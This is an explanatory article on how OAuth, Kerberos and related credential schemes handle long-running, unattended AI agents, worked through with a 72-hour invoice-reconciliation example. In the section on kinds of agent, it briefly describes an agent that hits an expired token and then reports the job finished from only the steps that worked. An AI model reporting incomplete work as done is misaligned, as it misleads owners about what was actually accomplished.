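# Credential lifetimes for AI agents that work for hours or days without a person present

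## Why expiring credentials and long-running agents conflict

Software that reads a person's mail or posts entries to a company's accounts needs a credential, a piece of data that shows the service that the software has permission. Most of these credentials on the web expire within minutes or hours. When one expires, the software obtains another. If it can't, it sends the person to a sign-in page, which works only if the person is there to sign in.

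Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages. People now leave agents working overnight or for several days, and set others to wake on a schedule. For much of that time nobody is available to sign in, so the system's designer has to decide in advance how long the agent's credentials last, what renews them and who can stop the renewal.

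### Tokens, servers and one ordinary sign-in

The usual way to issue these credentials is OAuth 2.0, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in October 2012. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice it replaced. A person gave an outside application their password, and the application stored it, typically in clear text. The application then had far broader access than it needed, with no time limit. The person could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all of them.

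OAuth uses a separate credential in place of the password and splits the work between two servers. The *resource server* holds the data, such as a mailbox, a set of accounts or a photo library. The *authorization server* records the user's consent and issues, renews and revokes credentials. One company may run both, and a single authorization server may issue credentials for several resource servers.

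The credentials come in two forms. An *access token* is a string that the application presents with each request to the resource server. It grants a particular range of permissions (the *scope*) for a particular duration. A *refresh token* usually lasts longer, and the application sends it only to the authorization server, which exchanges it for new access tokens without the user signing in again. The authorization server can decline to issue a refresh token.

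Hardt's own example is a person who wants an online printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The process runs like this:

1. The printing service sends her browser to the authorization server that the photo site trusts. The request carries the printing service's identifier, the scope it wants and an address to return to.
2. The authorization server asks her to sign in, and then asks whether she agrees to the access. Signing in proves who she is; agreeing grants the permission. The two usually happen within seconds of each other, but they are separate acts.
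3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorization code, which works once. Hardt recommends that it live for ten minutes at most.
4. The printing service sends that code directly to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity. Her browser has no part in this step, so the tokens never pass through it.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, the token's lifetime in seconds and, optionally, a refresh token. The lifetime in Hardt's sample reply is 3,600 seconds, or one hour.
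6. The printing service makes its first API call (a request from one program to another) by asking the photo site for the pictures and attaching the access token. The photo site validates the token and sends them.

She is done by step 3. The photo site will reject the token an hour later, but the printing service will already have fetched the photos.

### Why access tokens expire

The first reason credentials expire is to limit the damage from theft. The most common kind of access token works for anyone who presents it, and copies can leak through a log file, a badly written tool or a compromised machine. If the token lasts an hour, a thief has access only for the rest of that hour, unless the refresh token leaked too.

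Expiry also gives the authorization server, which issues access tokens, a regular chance to refuse a new one. Hardt allows two designs of access token. One is a reference number that the resource server looks up. The other carries its own authorization data and a signature, so the resource server can check it without contacting the authorization server. The second design is quick, but the resource server does not learn that the user has withdrawn consent. When the token expires, the application has to return to the authorization server. The server must authenticate the application and validate the refresh token before it issues anything new, and it can refuse at that point.

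The token's lifetime is the longest possible delay between a decision to cut off an application and that decision taking effect. With 60-minute tokens, the delay can reach an hour, and it averages half an hour if the decision comes at a random moment. *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, describes an everyday case in which a user removes an agent's permission on a settings page but, with some providers, the agent's current access token keeps working until it expires.

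### Three kinds of agent

The simplest case is an agent doing a single long task. The tianpan.co post describes a forty-minute run that fails at step 27 of 40 with a 401, the web's standard code for a missing or invalid credential. A person who gets a 401 on a website clicks again, but an agent's controlling program may record a failed step and prompt the model to try another way. The model may then report the job finished based on the steps that worked. The post is a practitioner's composite without data, though the sequence is plausible to anyone who has written retry logic.

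In Anthropic's sample of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, the agent was requesting missing credentials, tokens or access in 12% of the cases where it stopped itself. Someone was likely to be around to supply them in these sessions. The category also includes credentials that nobody had provided in the first place, so the 12% is not a rate of expiry.

A background task is one that the user starts and then leaves. The blog post *The Overnight Engineer* quotes OpenAI's announcement that developers hand long, hard jobs to Codex, the company's coding agent, and get work done "even while they sleep". If the agent gets the same 401 overnight, nobody deals with it until morning. The user's access rights can also change while the task runs. In another tianpan.co example, a user starts an agent at 9:00 and their employer removes them from its systems at 9:30. At 9:45 the agent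 is still acting in the name of someone who no longer works there, so a failed renewal would have been better.

A scheduled agent wakes every hour or every morning, does a little work and stops. Among the uses of its models that Anthropic rated most autonomous were system health checks, automatic meeting reminders and monitoring email for urgent messages, and it rated all three low on risk. One wake-up may take less than a minute, so the token rarely expires during the work. It expires between wake-ups, and the permission behind it has to last. An agent that wakes for a minute each morning runs for only about six hours a year but needs permission for the whole year. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when it defines such agents by the state they keep between sessions, whether or not they run continuously. It warns that a cached credential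 can "grant access long after the user intended it to lapse."

### How long agents actually run

Most agent work is still short. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. An hour-long token would therefore have outlasted all but about one in a thousand interactive turns. These figures are from the start of the year and from sessions with a person taking part, so they are a lower bound for unattended work.

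OpenAI's usage data points to heavier use, though much of it estimates how long tasks would take a person, not how long agents ran. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May it was 25.6% of the sampled users, according to the trade publication Virtualization Review (2026). A model produced those estimates, and they do not show that any agent ran for eight hours.

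A practitioner's summary with the same title as the study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI staff had a median daily Codex runtime of 2.5 hours on June 11. The 99th percentile was 71 agent-hours, which takes at least three agents. These are daily totals, so the 2.5 hours could be one long run or many short ones. Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI is an unusually favorable setting, where staff have no usage limits.

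Hosting companies' time limits are better evidence of how long customers can run agents than of how long they do. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts customers' agents on a service called AgentCore Runtime. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, the small virtual machines that the service uses by default can each run for up to 8 hours, and a larger type, called Instances, can run for up to 14 days. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, covered the recent 14-day option in August and described a setup in which a coordinating agent on a small machine passes long jobs to workers on Instances. If each token lasts 60 minutes, an agent must renew its token 7 times to run for 8 hours and 335 times to run for 14 days.

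An agent's session can outlast the machine it runs on. AWS shuts down an idle session's machine after 15 minutes by default and can later resume the session on a new one. An agent that kept its token only in the first machine's memory would lose it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a run of several days in which AI agents ported Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. From May 4 to May 14, about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code ran "continuously over the course of 11 days". Some agents wrote code while others reviewed and corrected it. The workflows produced 6,502 commits (recorded changes to the code), including 798 between 1 and 4 a.m. on May 6, according to Sumner's hourly record.

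Sumner's 11-day project shows that agents can keep producing work through the night. It is weaker evidence about agents whose owners are absent, because Sumner monitored the workflows on most of those days and changed them when they went wrong. He also works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used a model that the company had not yet released. The agents worked mostly on one codebase, which places fewer demands on credentials than a job spread across several companies' services.

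These durations are different from the "time horizon" published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic explains the difference using Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at nearly five hours. (Newer models have passed that.) The five hours measure how hard the task is for a person, and the model might finish it much faster. An agent may also take three days to do an afternoon's work for a person because it spends most of that time waiting for replies.

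### The invoice agent

The example from here on is an agent of that slow kind. Its owner, a company's finance manager, asks it to reconcile a quarter's invoices. The agent reads invoices and supplier correspondence in a mail account, compares them with the entries in an accounting API, posts corrections there, and looks up contracts on a shared drive. When an invoice doesn't match, it writes to the supplier and carries on with the others until an answer arrives. The job is one long task that takes 72 hours, and it also becomes a background task once the owner goes home.

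Suppose the three services have separate authorization servers and each issues 60-minute access tokens. The agent gets its first token for each service when the owner consents, and that token covers the first hour. Each of the remaining 71 hours needs a new token, so the agent makes 71 renewals per service and 213 in all. A run of length *T* with tokens of lifetime *L* needs *T*/*L* − 1 renewals per service when *L* divides *T* evenly. With 15-minute tokens, the agent would make 861 renewals in all.

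The figure of 213 is a minimum, reached only if the agent renews each token exactly when it expires. The tianpan.co post recommends renewing after 70 to 80% of a token's life, and renewing every 45 minutes would bring the total to 285.

Most of these renewals happen while the owner is asleep or away, even if the job starts at the most convenient time. Suppose it runs from 9 a.m. on Monday to 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the owner is at work from nine to five every day. Of the 71 hourly renewals for each service, 45 fall outside working hours, counting those at nine and five as inside. Across the three services, that is 135 of 213 renewals. If the job started on a Friday evening, many more would fall outside working hours.

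If the accounting service refuses a renewal at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent can still read mail and open contracts but can't post corrections, so the accounts stay half reconciled for six hours until the owner gets in. A 72-hour token would prevent that, but a copy stolen in the first hour would work for up to three days, and each issuer would lose all 71 hourly chances to refuse a renewal. Short-lived tokens keep both of these protections, which are the reason for expiry, but something other than the owner has to renew the tokens overnight.

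There are five main answers: renewing silently with a refresh token, leaving renewal to a separate service up to a fixed limit, asking the owner to approve again during the work, renewing only while the task is still active, and checking the agent's authority at each action. Their supporters disagree mainly about whether short expiry limits harm when renewal is automatic, and whether repeated approval by a person amounts to oversight.

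## One consent, then silent renewal with refresh tokens

The usual way to keep an agent working is to ask its owner for consent once. The finance manager signs in to the mail, accounting and shared-drive services at 9 a.m. on Monday and agrees to the agent's access. Each authorization server issues a refresh token along with the first access token. The agent's software then uses the refresh tokens to make all 213 renewals, and the manager sees none of them.

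### The case for asking once

The crudest way to maintain an agent's access overnight is a credential that never expires. The e-commerce company Shopify has offered apps non-expiring tokens for background work such as scheduled jobs. According to Shopify's *Access tokens*, such a token works until the merchant uninstalls the app or someone revokes the app's secret.

Shopify is replacing permanent access tokens with ones that expire and can be refreshed. Shopify's *Offline access tokens now support expiry and refresh* introduced the option of a 60-minute access token with a refresh token. New public apps have had to use these expiring tokens since April 1, 2026, and all new apps must do so from December 1. From April 1, 2027, Shopify will reject requests to its main APIs from public apps that still use permanent tokens. Silent renewal is often the stricter choice for unattended software, because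 the alternative is a token that never expires.

Refresh tokens also provide an hourly chance to cut off the invoice agent, which a single 72-hour token would not. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adds in RFC 9700, its January 2025 security guidance, that refresh tokens make OAuth safer because they let servers issue short-lived, narrowly scoped access tokens.

Under Hardt's rules, a refresh request also must not ask for any scope the owner didn't originally grant, though it may ask for less. If the owner only let the agent read contracts on the shared drive, renewing its token won't let it delete them.

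Tabata points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that companies have run background jobs with offline access for many years, and that refresh tokens suit agents that go on working after the user has left. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence that one consent is enough for an agent. A nightly backup does the same thing every night, so the person who approved it knew what they were approving. The invoice agent decides what to post as suppliers' replies come in, and its owner agreed to "post corrections" without seeing any of them. A successful renewal shows that the software still holds a working refresh token and that the server has no reason on record to refuse, but not that the owner still wants the work done.

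### The refresh exchange

Hardt sets out the exchange, which needs no browser and no user:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the accounting API with its access token and gets a 401. If the software already knows that the token has expired, it skips this step.
2. It sends the authorization server a refresh request, which contains the refresh token and, optionally, a narrower scope.
3. If the software has a secret of its own, it proves its identity in the same request.
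4. The authorization server checks that it issued this refresh token to this software and that the token is still valid.
5. The server returns a new access token. It may also return a new refresh token, in which case the software must discard the old one.
6. The software repeats its request to the accounting API with the new access token.

Step 3 depends on where the software runs. A program on a company's server can keep a secret, and OAuth calls it a *confidential client*. A program on the user's machine, such as a command-line coding agent, is a *public client*. Anyone with access to the machine could extract a secret built into the program, so the authorization server can't rely on one. Without further protection, anyone who holds a public client's refresh token can use it.

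### Asking for a refresh token

The exchange works only if the authorization server issued a refresh token, and OAuth has no standard way for software to request one. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, defines a scope named `offline_access`, which software adds to the consent request to ask for continued access while the user is away. Some authorization servers issue refresh tokens only to software that requests this scope.

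Until recently, many agent applications didn't request `offline_access`, the OpenID Connect scope used to ask for a refresh token. The problem came up around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, reported that Cursor, Claude and VS Code were among the major MCP clients that didn't request the scope because they couldn't tell whether a given server supported or required it.

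In a post for Arcade, a company that builds tools for agents, Dawson explains why developers missed the problem. The first sign-in and the first tool call both work, the developer stops for the day, and the client doesn't need the refresh token until the next morning. The invoice agent would run into the problem sooner. With hourly tokens and no refresh token, it would lose access at 10 a.m. on Monday, with 71 hours of work left.

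MCP adopted Dawson's guidance in its July 28 release. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that wants refresh tokens should declare that it can use them, and may add `offline_access` when the authorization server lists that scope as supported. The client must keep the tokens confidential and must not assume that it will get any. Dawson considered requiring servers to issue refresh tokens every time but rejected this, partly because some clients can't store them safely.

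The companion page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients and recommends short-lived access tokens. It doesn't specify how short, and it sets no idle limit or maximum lifetime. Anyone connecting an agent through MCP therefore depends on each provider's choices and needs a plan for providers that issue no refresh tokens.

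### Lifetimes at five providers

Two limits determine how long silent renewal can continue. An *idle limit* is the time after which an unused refresh token stops working. An *absolute ceiling* is the date after which no renewal is possible, however active the agent is. The IETF recommends an idle limit, leaves its length to the provider, and sets no ceiling.

The Shopify figures below come from Shopify. The rest come from *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software. A dash means WorkOS gives no figure.

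| Provider | Access token | Refresh token expires | Absolute ceiling | Refresh token after a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify (expiring offline tokens) | 1 hour | 90 days after issue | None stated | Replaced |
| Google | – | After 6 months without use | 7 days for apps in testing with an external consent screen | Often unchanged |
| Microsoft | – | 90 days for most uses; 24 hours for single-page web apps | – | – |
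| GitHub Apps (acting for a user) | 8 hours | 6 months | – | Replaced |
| Slack (with rotation switched on) | 12 hours | – | – | Replaced |

Shopify documents no absolute ceiling. It advises apps for dormant stores to refresh at least once every 90 days to keep their access, so an app that does this can continue until the merchant removes it. Google's published apps have an idle limit, and WorkOS mentions no ceiling for them. GitHub's six months and Microsoft's 90 days could be either idle limits or ceilings, and WorkOS doesn't specify which. If each new refresh token starts a fresh period, an active agent never reaches the limit, but if the new token inherits the old one's expiry date, the figure is a ceiling.

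Of these limits, only Microsoft's 24-hour tokens would stop the invoice agent within its 72 hours. An agent that runs every morning stays far from any idle limit. A 90-day refresh token will usually expire before a quarterly agent's next run, because most quarters last 91 or 92 days. Google's seven-day limit affects developers who move from testing to real use. WorkOS describes integrations that work in development and fail about a week after launch.

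Access-token lifetimes also determine how often renewal can go wrong. A 72-hour job needs 71 renewals at Shopify, 8 at GitHub and 5 at Slack. Shopify's shorter tokens make a cut-off take effect faster, but they give the agent's software about fourteen times as many chances to make a mistake as Slack's do.

### Rotation and reuse detection

For public clients, the IETF requires one of two protections against a copied refresh token. The server can bind the token to a cryptographic key that the software holds, so that a copy is useless without the key. Or it can use *rotation*, in which the server issues a new refresh token at every renewal, invalidates the old one, and records the link between them.

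Rotation allows *reuse detection*. Suppose the agent holds refresh token R1 and a thief copies it. Whoever refreshes first gets a replacement, R2, and the other will sooner or later present the old R1. The server can't determine which one is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token and both lose access. The agent then has to go back to the user for a new authorization.

A person at the keyboard can fix this by signing in once more, but if it happens to the invoice agent at night, the work stops until the owner arrives.

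### When two sub-agents refresh at once

A legitimate agent can fail the same check. This could happen if the invoice agent splits the accounting work between two sub-agents (further copies of the model) that share one set of saved credentials.

1. At 2:00 a.m. on Tuesday the accounting access token expires, and both sub-agents get a 401.
2. Sub-agent A's software sends R1. The server returns a new access token and R2, and marks R1 as replaced.
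3. A fraction of a second later, sub-agent B's software also sends R1.
4. The server receives a replaced token, treats it as stolen, and revokes R2. B gets an error and can't post corrections.
5. A may work normally until 3:00, when its access token expires. It presents R2 and gets the same error.
6. No software can repair this. The accounting work stops until the owner signs in again at nine.

Step 5 varies by provider. The refresh-token section of the IETF's guidance mentions revocation only for the refresh token. According to WorkOS, the sign-in provider Auth0 cancels the whole chain, including the newest access token, so A would fail at once. If only the refresh token is revoked, the failure is harder to diagnose because the error at 3:00 was caused an hour earlier.

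A small chance of collision per renewal adds up over a long job. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of renewals collided in this way and every collision broke the connection. One connection would then have about a 49% chance (0.99 to the power 71) of surviving its 71 renewals, and all three would have about a 12% chance of surviving their combined 213. At a collision rate of 0.1%, the chance of all three surviving would be about 81%.

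Running more sub-agents raises the collision rate. Scalekit cites community reports of up to roughly a thousand parallel sub-agents in sessions with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and argues that this makes a rare race condition common. The reports are secondhand and Scalekit sells authentication software to fix the problem, but its reasoning is sound wherever sub-agents share a refresh token without coordination.

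### Reports from coding agents

Users of popular coding agents have run into failures of this kind, mostly with the login to the agent itself. OpenAI's Codex is the clearest case. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a change note from a copy of the Codex code, quotes the error users saw, which said that the refresh token "was already used" and that they should sign in again. Codex already guarded against this by reloading the saved credentials before refreshing and checking whether another running copy had updated them. One of its interfaces lacked that check, and the change added it.

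The evidence for Claude Code comes from an automated site that republishes bug reports with its own diagnoses. SynapseAI's *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns* describes a user who started three or four parallel agents and whose parent session intermittently lost its login partway through. The suggested workaround was to run at most three agents and start them 30 seconds apart. In another report on the site, a user wrote a wrapper that forces a refresh before a batch of work, so that the batch finishes before the next refresh is due. This helps with jobs shorter than one token's life, but not with a 72-hour job.

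The users who filed these reports were guessing at causes, and they didn't all blame the server's theft check. In one SynapseAI copy, the reporter attributes the logouts to programs on the same machine queuing for a local lock. A Cursor user's post, *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, says that on a May 2026 build with about four windows open, at least one MCP connection showed "Needs login" within a day. The windows may have been invalidating each other's tokens, or Cursor may not have been using its refresh tokens at all. These reports show that people do lose overnight access, but not how often.

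### Repairs in the agent's software

The obvious fix is to let only one process refresh. It takes a lock, checks whether the token still needs renewing, refreshes it and saves the result, while the others wait and then read the saved result. Shopify recommends this for each shop. An agent's main program can also keep the refresh token and give sub-agents only access tokens. Renewal by a separate service, covered next, extends this idea.

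A lock that several machines share usually has a time limit, so that a crashed process can't block the rest forever. WorkOS points out the weakness in this. If the process holding the lock pauses for longer than the limit, the lock passes to another process and both may refresh. WorkOS therefore treats the lock as a way to make collisions rarer and recommends three cheaper measures before it:

- Refresh in the background at about 75% of the token's life, with some random variation, so that working requests rarely find an expired token.
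- Within one process, make simultaneous requests share a single refresh.
- Store a version number with the saved token, and save a new token only if the number hasn't changed since the process read it. A slow process then can't overwrite a newer token with an older one.

None of these measures, WorkOS concedes, rules out two refresh requests reaching the provider.

A lock also doesn't help if the authorization server issues R2 but the network drops the response, or if the machine crashes before it saves the new token. The software still has R1 and tries it again, which looks exactly like a thief using a stolen token, and only the provider can choose to tolerate that reuse.

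### Repairs at the provider

Some providers allow a grace period. WorkOS reports that Okta, another sign-in provider, accepts a replaced refresh token for 30 seconds by default and that customers can set the period from 0 to 60 seconds. A second request within that time gets the same replacement as the first, so both sub-agents in the example would have kept working. Auth0 offers a similar adjustable grace period.

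Shopify recently gave apps much longer to reuse an old refresh token. Shopify's *More resilient refreshes for expiring offline access tokens* explains that the limit was previously 60 minutes. An app can now reuse the old token until it first uses the replacement, which proves that the app received it. The old token also stops working 30 days after its first use or at the end of its original 90 days, whichever comes first.

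The difference matters if, for example, a machine loses a reply at 2 a.m. and nobody restarts it until 9 a.m. Under the old rule, the saved token would have stopped working at 3 a.m., and the merchant would have had to open the app again. Under the new rule, the app refreshes at 9 a.m. and continues working.

A longer tolerance also helps a thief, because a copy of the old token works for as long as the original does. For an app that refreshes hourly, that is normally about an hour. The risk is smaller for Shopify than it would be for many providers, because its apps have their own secrets, and Hardt's rules require an app with a secret to present it at every refresh. A coding agent on a laptop has no such protection, so a tolerance of seconds, like Okta's, suits it better.

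The change doesn't remove every race condition at Shopify, which still advises apps to run one refresh at a time. If an app refreshes its token while also obtaining a new one through a signed-in merchant, each operation invalidates the other's token, and one of the two is already invalid when the app receives it.

### Expired access tokens and revoked refresh tokens

An expired access token is routine, so the software should renew it and continue. If the refresh token has been revoked, the software should stop, because only the user can restore access. The two errors come from different servers, so in principle they are easy to tell apart.

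| What the software receives | What it usually means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 401 from the resource server | The access token has expired | Refresh once and repeat the request |
| Timeout or server error from the authorization server | A temporary fault; the refresh may or may not have gone through | Wait and retry, within limits |
| `invalid_grant` from the authorization server | The refresh token has expired, or the server has revoked or replaced it | Reload the saved credentials; if nothing newer is there, stop and tell the owner |

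The last row needs care because Hardt uses `invalid_grant` for tokens that are invalid, expired or revoked. According to WorkOS, Microsoft returns it for expired tokens, disabled users and changed passwords, and puts the actual cause in a secondary code. The error can also occur because another process refreshed the session a moment earlier. *fix(auth): recover from concurrent session refreshes*, a change to a command-line tool, handles that case by checking for a newer saved session. This works only if the server hasn't cancelled the whole chain of tokens. When the provider explicitly reports that a token was reused, WorkOS advises against any retry.

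Software that mistakes a temporary fault for a revocation abandons a job that would have recovered within minutes, while the opposite mistake leaves it retrying all night and buries the one error the owner needed to see. Some revocations are deliberate. Inventive HQ, a vendor's help site, lists a changed password, a sign-out and an administrator ending the session among the reasons that Claude Code's silent renewal fails. The agent's software shouldn't try to get around these decisions.

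Some of the reported failures were hard to notice. In *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4* and *Claude integration in Xcode 26.4 results in 401 after some time*, a user of Apple's development software found that Claude stopped working after a day or so and reported an expired token. Restarting didn't help, but signing out and in again did. A user in the thread *Xcode 26.4 rc* had a similar failure while the settings page still showed the account as signed in. The help site ClawKit describes a reused refresh token causing OpenClaw, an agent program that can run several agents on one login, to switch to a different model. The work would continue, and the owner might never learn why the results had changed.

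The invoice agent's failure would be even harder to notice if the mail service revoked the agent's refresh token on Tuesday night and the mail tool returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent would conclude that no supplier had replied and might mark those invoices as unanswered. To prevent this, the program around the model has to detect the revocation, record which corrections the agent has already posted, pause everything that depends on mail, and send the owner a message that names the service to sign in to.

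## Renewal by a separate service, up to a fixed limit

An agent that renews its own access has to keep a refresh token where its software can reach it, and a thief who steals the token may be able to renew access too. The alternative is to give the agent only short-lived credentials, have a separate service decide on each renewal, and set in advance a date after which nobody can renew. The agent can still work through the night, but a leaked credential soon stops working, and a forgotten agent loses its access on a known day.

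People who ran long computing jobs renewed credentials this way decades before AI agents, and some of their jobs outlasted the limit.

### Kerberos tickets and their two end times

Kerberos is a sign-in system that began at MIT in the 1980s. A user proves their identity once to a central server, the key distribution center (KDC), and gets a *ticket* that other services on the network accept. As with an access token, a longer lifetime helps long jobs finish but gives a thief more time to use a stolen ticket.

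Neuman (1989), in *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, put two times in the ticket. The *end time* is when the ticket stops working, and the *renew-till time* is when renewal stops being possible. Under this plan the KDC handles a renewal in three steps:

1. It checks the ticket's original sign-in time against a "hot list" of stolen tickets.
2. It issues a new ticket that starts now. The new end time is the earliest of three times: now plus the old ticket's length, now plus the length the user asked for, and the renew-till time.
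3. It copies the renew-till time and the original sign-in time into the new ticket unchanged.

Step 3 makes the renew-till time an absolute limit. If each renewal set a new renew-till time, an active job could keep renewing its ticket indefinitely. Copying the sign-in time also lets one entry on the hot list block renewal of every ticket descended from the same sign-in. Neuman adds that a service can set its own stricter limit and refuse tickets whose original sign-in is too old.

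Windows networks use Kerberos with default limits of 10 hours per ticket and seven days for renewal. An eight-day job would renew its ticket 16 times, the last at hour 160. That last ticket would last only 8 hours, because the seven-day limit falls at hour 168, and the job would lose access with a day of work left. Administrators can change both limits, and Microsoft gives the example of tickets that must be renewed every day for a month or a year.

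*The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), the current version of the standard, keeps both the end time and the renewal limit. An earlier version, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, also has a rule that the KDC won't renew a ticket whose end time has passed. If a machine with a 10-hour ticket is off for 11 hours, its job loses access even though the renewal limit may be days away. In OAuth, by contrast, a refresh token still works after the access token has expired.

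### Hadoop's named renewer

Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, had a harder version of the problem. One job may consist of thousands of tasks. If every task signed in through Kerberos, the requests could overwhelm the KDC, and the user's Kerberos credentials would have to be copied to every machine.

Hadoop's solution was the *delegation token*. The user's software signs in through Kerberos once, asks the file system's central server for a token, and names a *renewer*, usually the cluster's job scheduler. The tasks use the token to read and write files. Only the renewer can extend the token, and it has to prove its own identity through Kerberos to do so. A thief who copies the token from a task can read and write the user's files but can't extend the token.

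By default, each renewal extends the token by 24 hours and the maximum lifetime is seven days. The invoice agent would need two renewals to cover its 72 hours. An agent using the 14-day machines that AWS offers would lose access halfway through.

Separating the renewer from the tasks gives limited protection against stolen tokens. When the scheduler renews a Hadoop token, the file server extends the expiry date in its own records and the token doesn't change. Each renewal therefore also extends the life of any stolen copy, which works until the seven days run out or the scheduler cancels the token at the end of the job. An OAuth renewal produces a new access token, so a copy of the old one still expires at its original time.

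The seven-day limit caused little trouble while Hadoop mostly ran batch jobs that finished in hours. It became a problem with streaming jobs, which process data continuously and have no planned end. A job built with Spark, a data-processing tool, could run well for a week and then fail because the file server no longer accepted its token. The scheduler couldn't renew the token past its maximum lifetime.

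Operators could restart the job every week or raise the limit for the whole cluster. Spark later let users submit a job with a *keytab*, a file that holds their long-term Kerberos keys, so that the job could sign in by itself and get new delegation tokens indefinitely. The limit was too short for the work, so people gave their jobs a credential that is much more powerful than a delegation token and lasts until someone changes the keys.

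### Choosing the ceiling

The owner of an agent can avoid that outcome by setting the ceiling to suit the job. A ceiling has a practical advantage over other causes of lost access because its date is known from the start. A provider may revoke a refresh token without warning, but the agent's software can warn the owner about a ceiling days ahead.

A limit of exactly 72 hours would stop the invoice agent on Thursday morning even if one supplier had yet to reply. A limit of 5 p.m. on Friday, 104 hours after the start, leaves more than a day to spare and falls while the owner is at work. If the agent is still waiting for replies on Friday morning, its software can ask the owner, who has until 5 p.m. to decide, to extend the limit.

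This ceiling does little against theft, because a thief who gains the power to renew an hour after the start could use it for another 103 hours, which is enough time to copy a mailbox. It helps much more against neglect, since without a ceiling, a scheduled agent set up for a single quarter's accounts can keep its access for years.

The limit has to be long enough that owners rarely need to extend it. If they must extend it every day, they are reapproving the agent daily, which has problems of its own.

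### A standing delegation that cannot act

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies a fixed limit to agents that run on a schedule. Its framework, AgentBound, replaces the single renewable credential with two. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which specifies the agent, the most it may ever do, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. The standing delegation can't be used on any outside service, and only lets AgentBound's software create short-lived *task delegations*.

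At the start of each run, the software:

1. checks the standing delegation;
2. fetches the latest version of the owner's rules for the agent, which Kaul and colleagues call its constitution;
3. creates a task delegation with its own identifier, a scope no wider than the standing delegation's, a short expiry and a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules it fetched.

If the finance manager decides on Tuesday that corrections above $10,000 need her approval, a daily agent will follow the new rule on Wednesday without her authorizing the agent again. A refresh token only renews the permission she gave on the first day, so her later rules have to reach the agent some other way.

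Exposure falls most for agents that do a little work at long intervals. If an agent runs once a day and gets a 15-minute task delegation for each run, a usable credential exists for about 1% of the day. For the rest of the day, a thief who broke into the agent's files would find nothing that outside services accept.

The design suits the 72-hour invoice job less well. Rule changes take effect at the next run, and the invoice job is a single run, so a rule the manager changes on Tuesday might not apply until the following quarter. She could divide the job into hourly cycles, each with its own task delegation, but the agent's software would then have to save its progress and resume 71 times.

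AgentBound is still a design without test results. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark and say they will report results later. It mainly measures how often the framework reaches the right decision and how often a forbidden action gets through. None of the benchmark's five groups of scenarios specifically tests renewal or stolen credentials, so even good results would be little evidence of whether the two-level design limits theft.

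### Asking the company's identity provider again

Many companies have an *identity provider*, a central system through which employees sign in to all their applications. An IETF working group is drafting a way for that system to decide on agents' access too. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the ID-JAG, a short-lived signed statement in the common JSON Web Token (JWT) format. An application gets the ID-JAG from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at another company's service. The May 21, 2026 version is a working draft, not yet a standard.

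For the accounting service, the invoice agent would proceed like this:

1. The finance manager signs in to the agent through the identity provider. The agent's software receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, and may also receive a refresh token from the identity provider.
2. The software sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the accounting service.
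3. The identity provider checks the company's policy on whether this agent may act for this person at this service. If so, it returns an ID-JAG, which lasts five minutes in one of the draft's examples.
4. The software presents the ID-JAG to the accounting service's authorization server and proves its own identity there.
5. That server checks the ID-JAG, applies its own policy and issues an access token.

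The manager doesn't see a consent screen for the accounting service because the company has already decided whether to allow access. The draft also recommends that the accounting service's authorization server not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent has to present an ID-JAG again, and if the old one has expired, it has to go back to the identity provider for a new one.

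The draft therefore removes refresh tokens from the individual services but allows one at the identity provider. If the ID token has expired, the agent's software may use that refresh token to get a new ID token. Some identity providers may also accept the refresh token directly in exchange for an ID-JAG. If neither works, the user has to sign in again.

An agent that never requested the identity provider's refresh token can't work for long before someone has to sign in again. In the draft's example of an AI agent, the software doesn't request a refresh token, the ID token lasts one hour and the access token lasts 24 hours. With those settings, the invoice agent's first access token would expire at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The ID token would have expired 23 hours earlier, so the manager would have to sign in again with 48 hours of work left.

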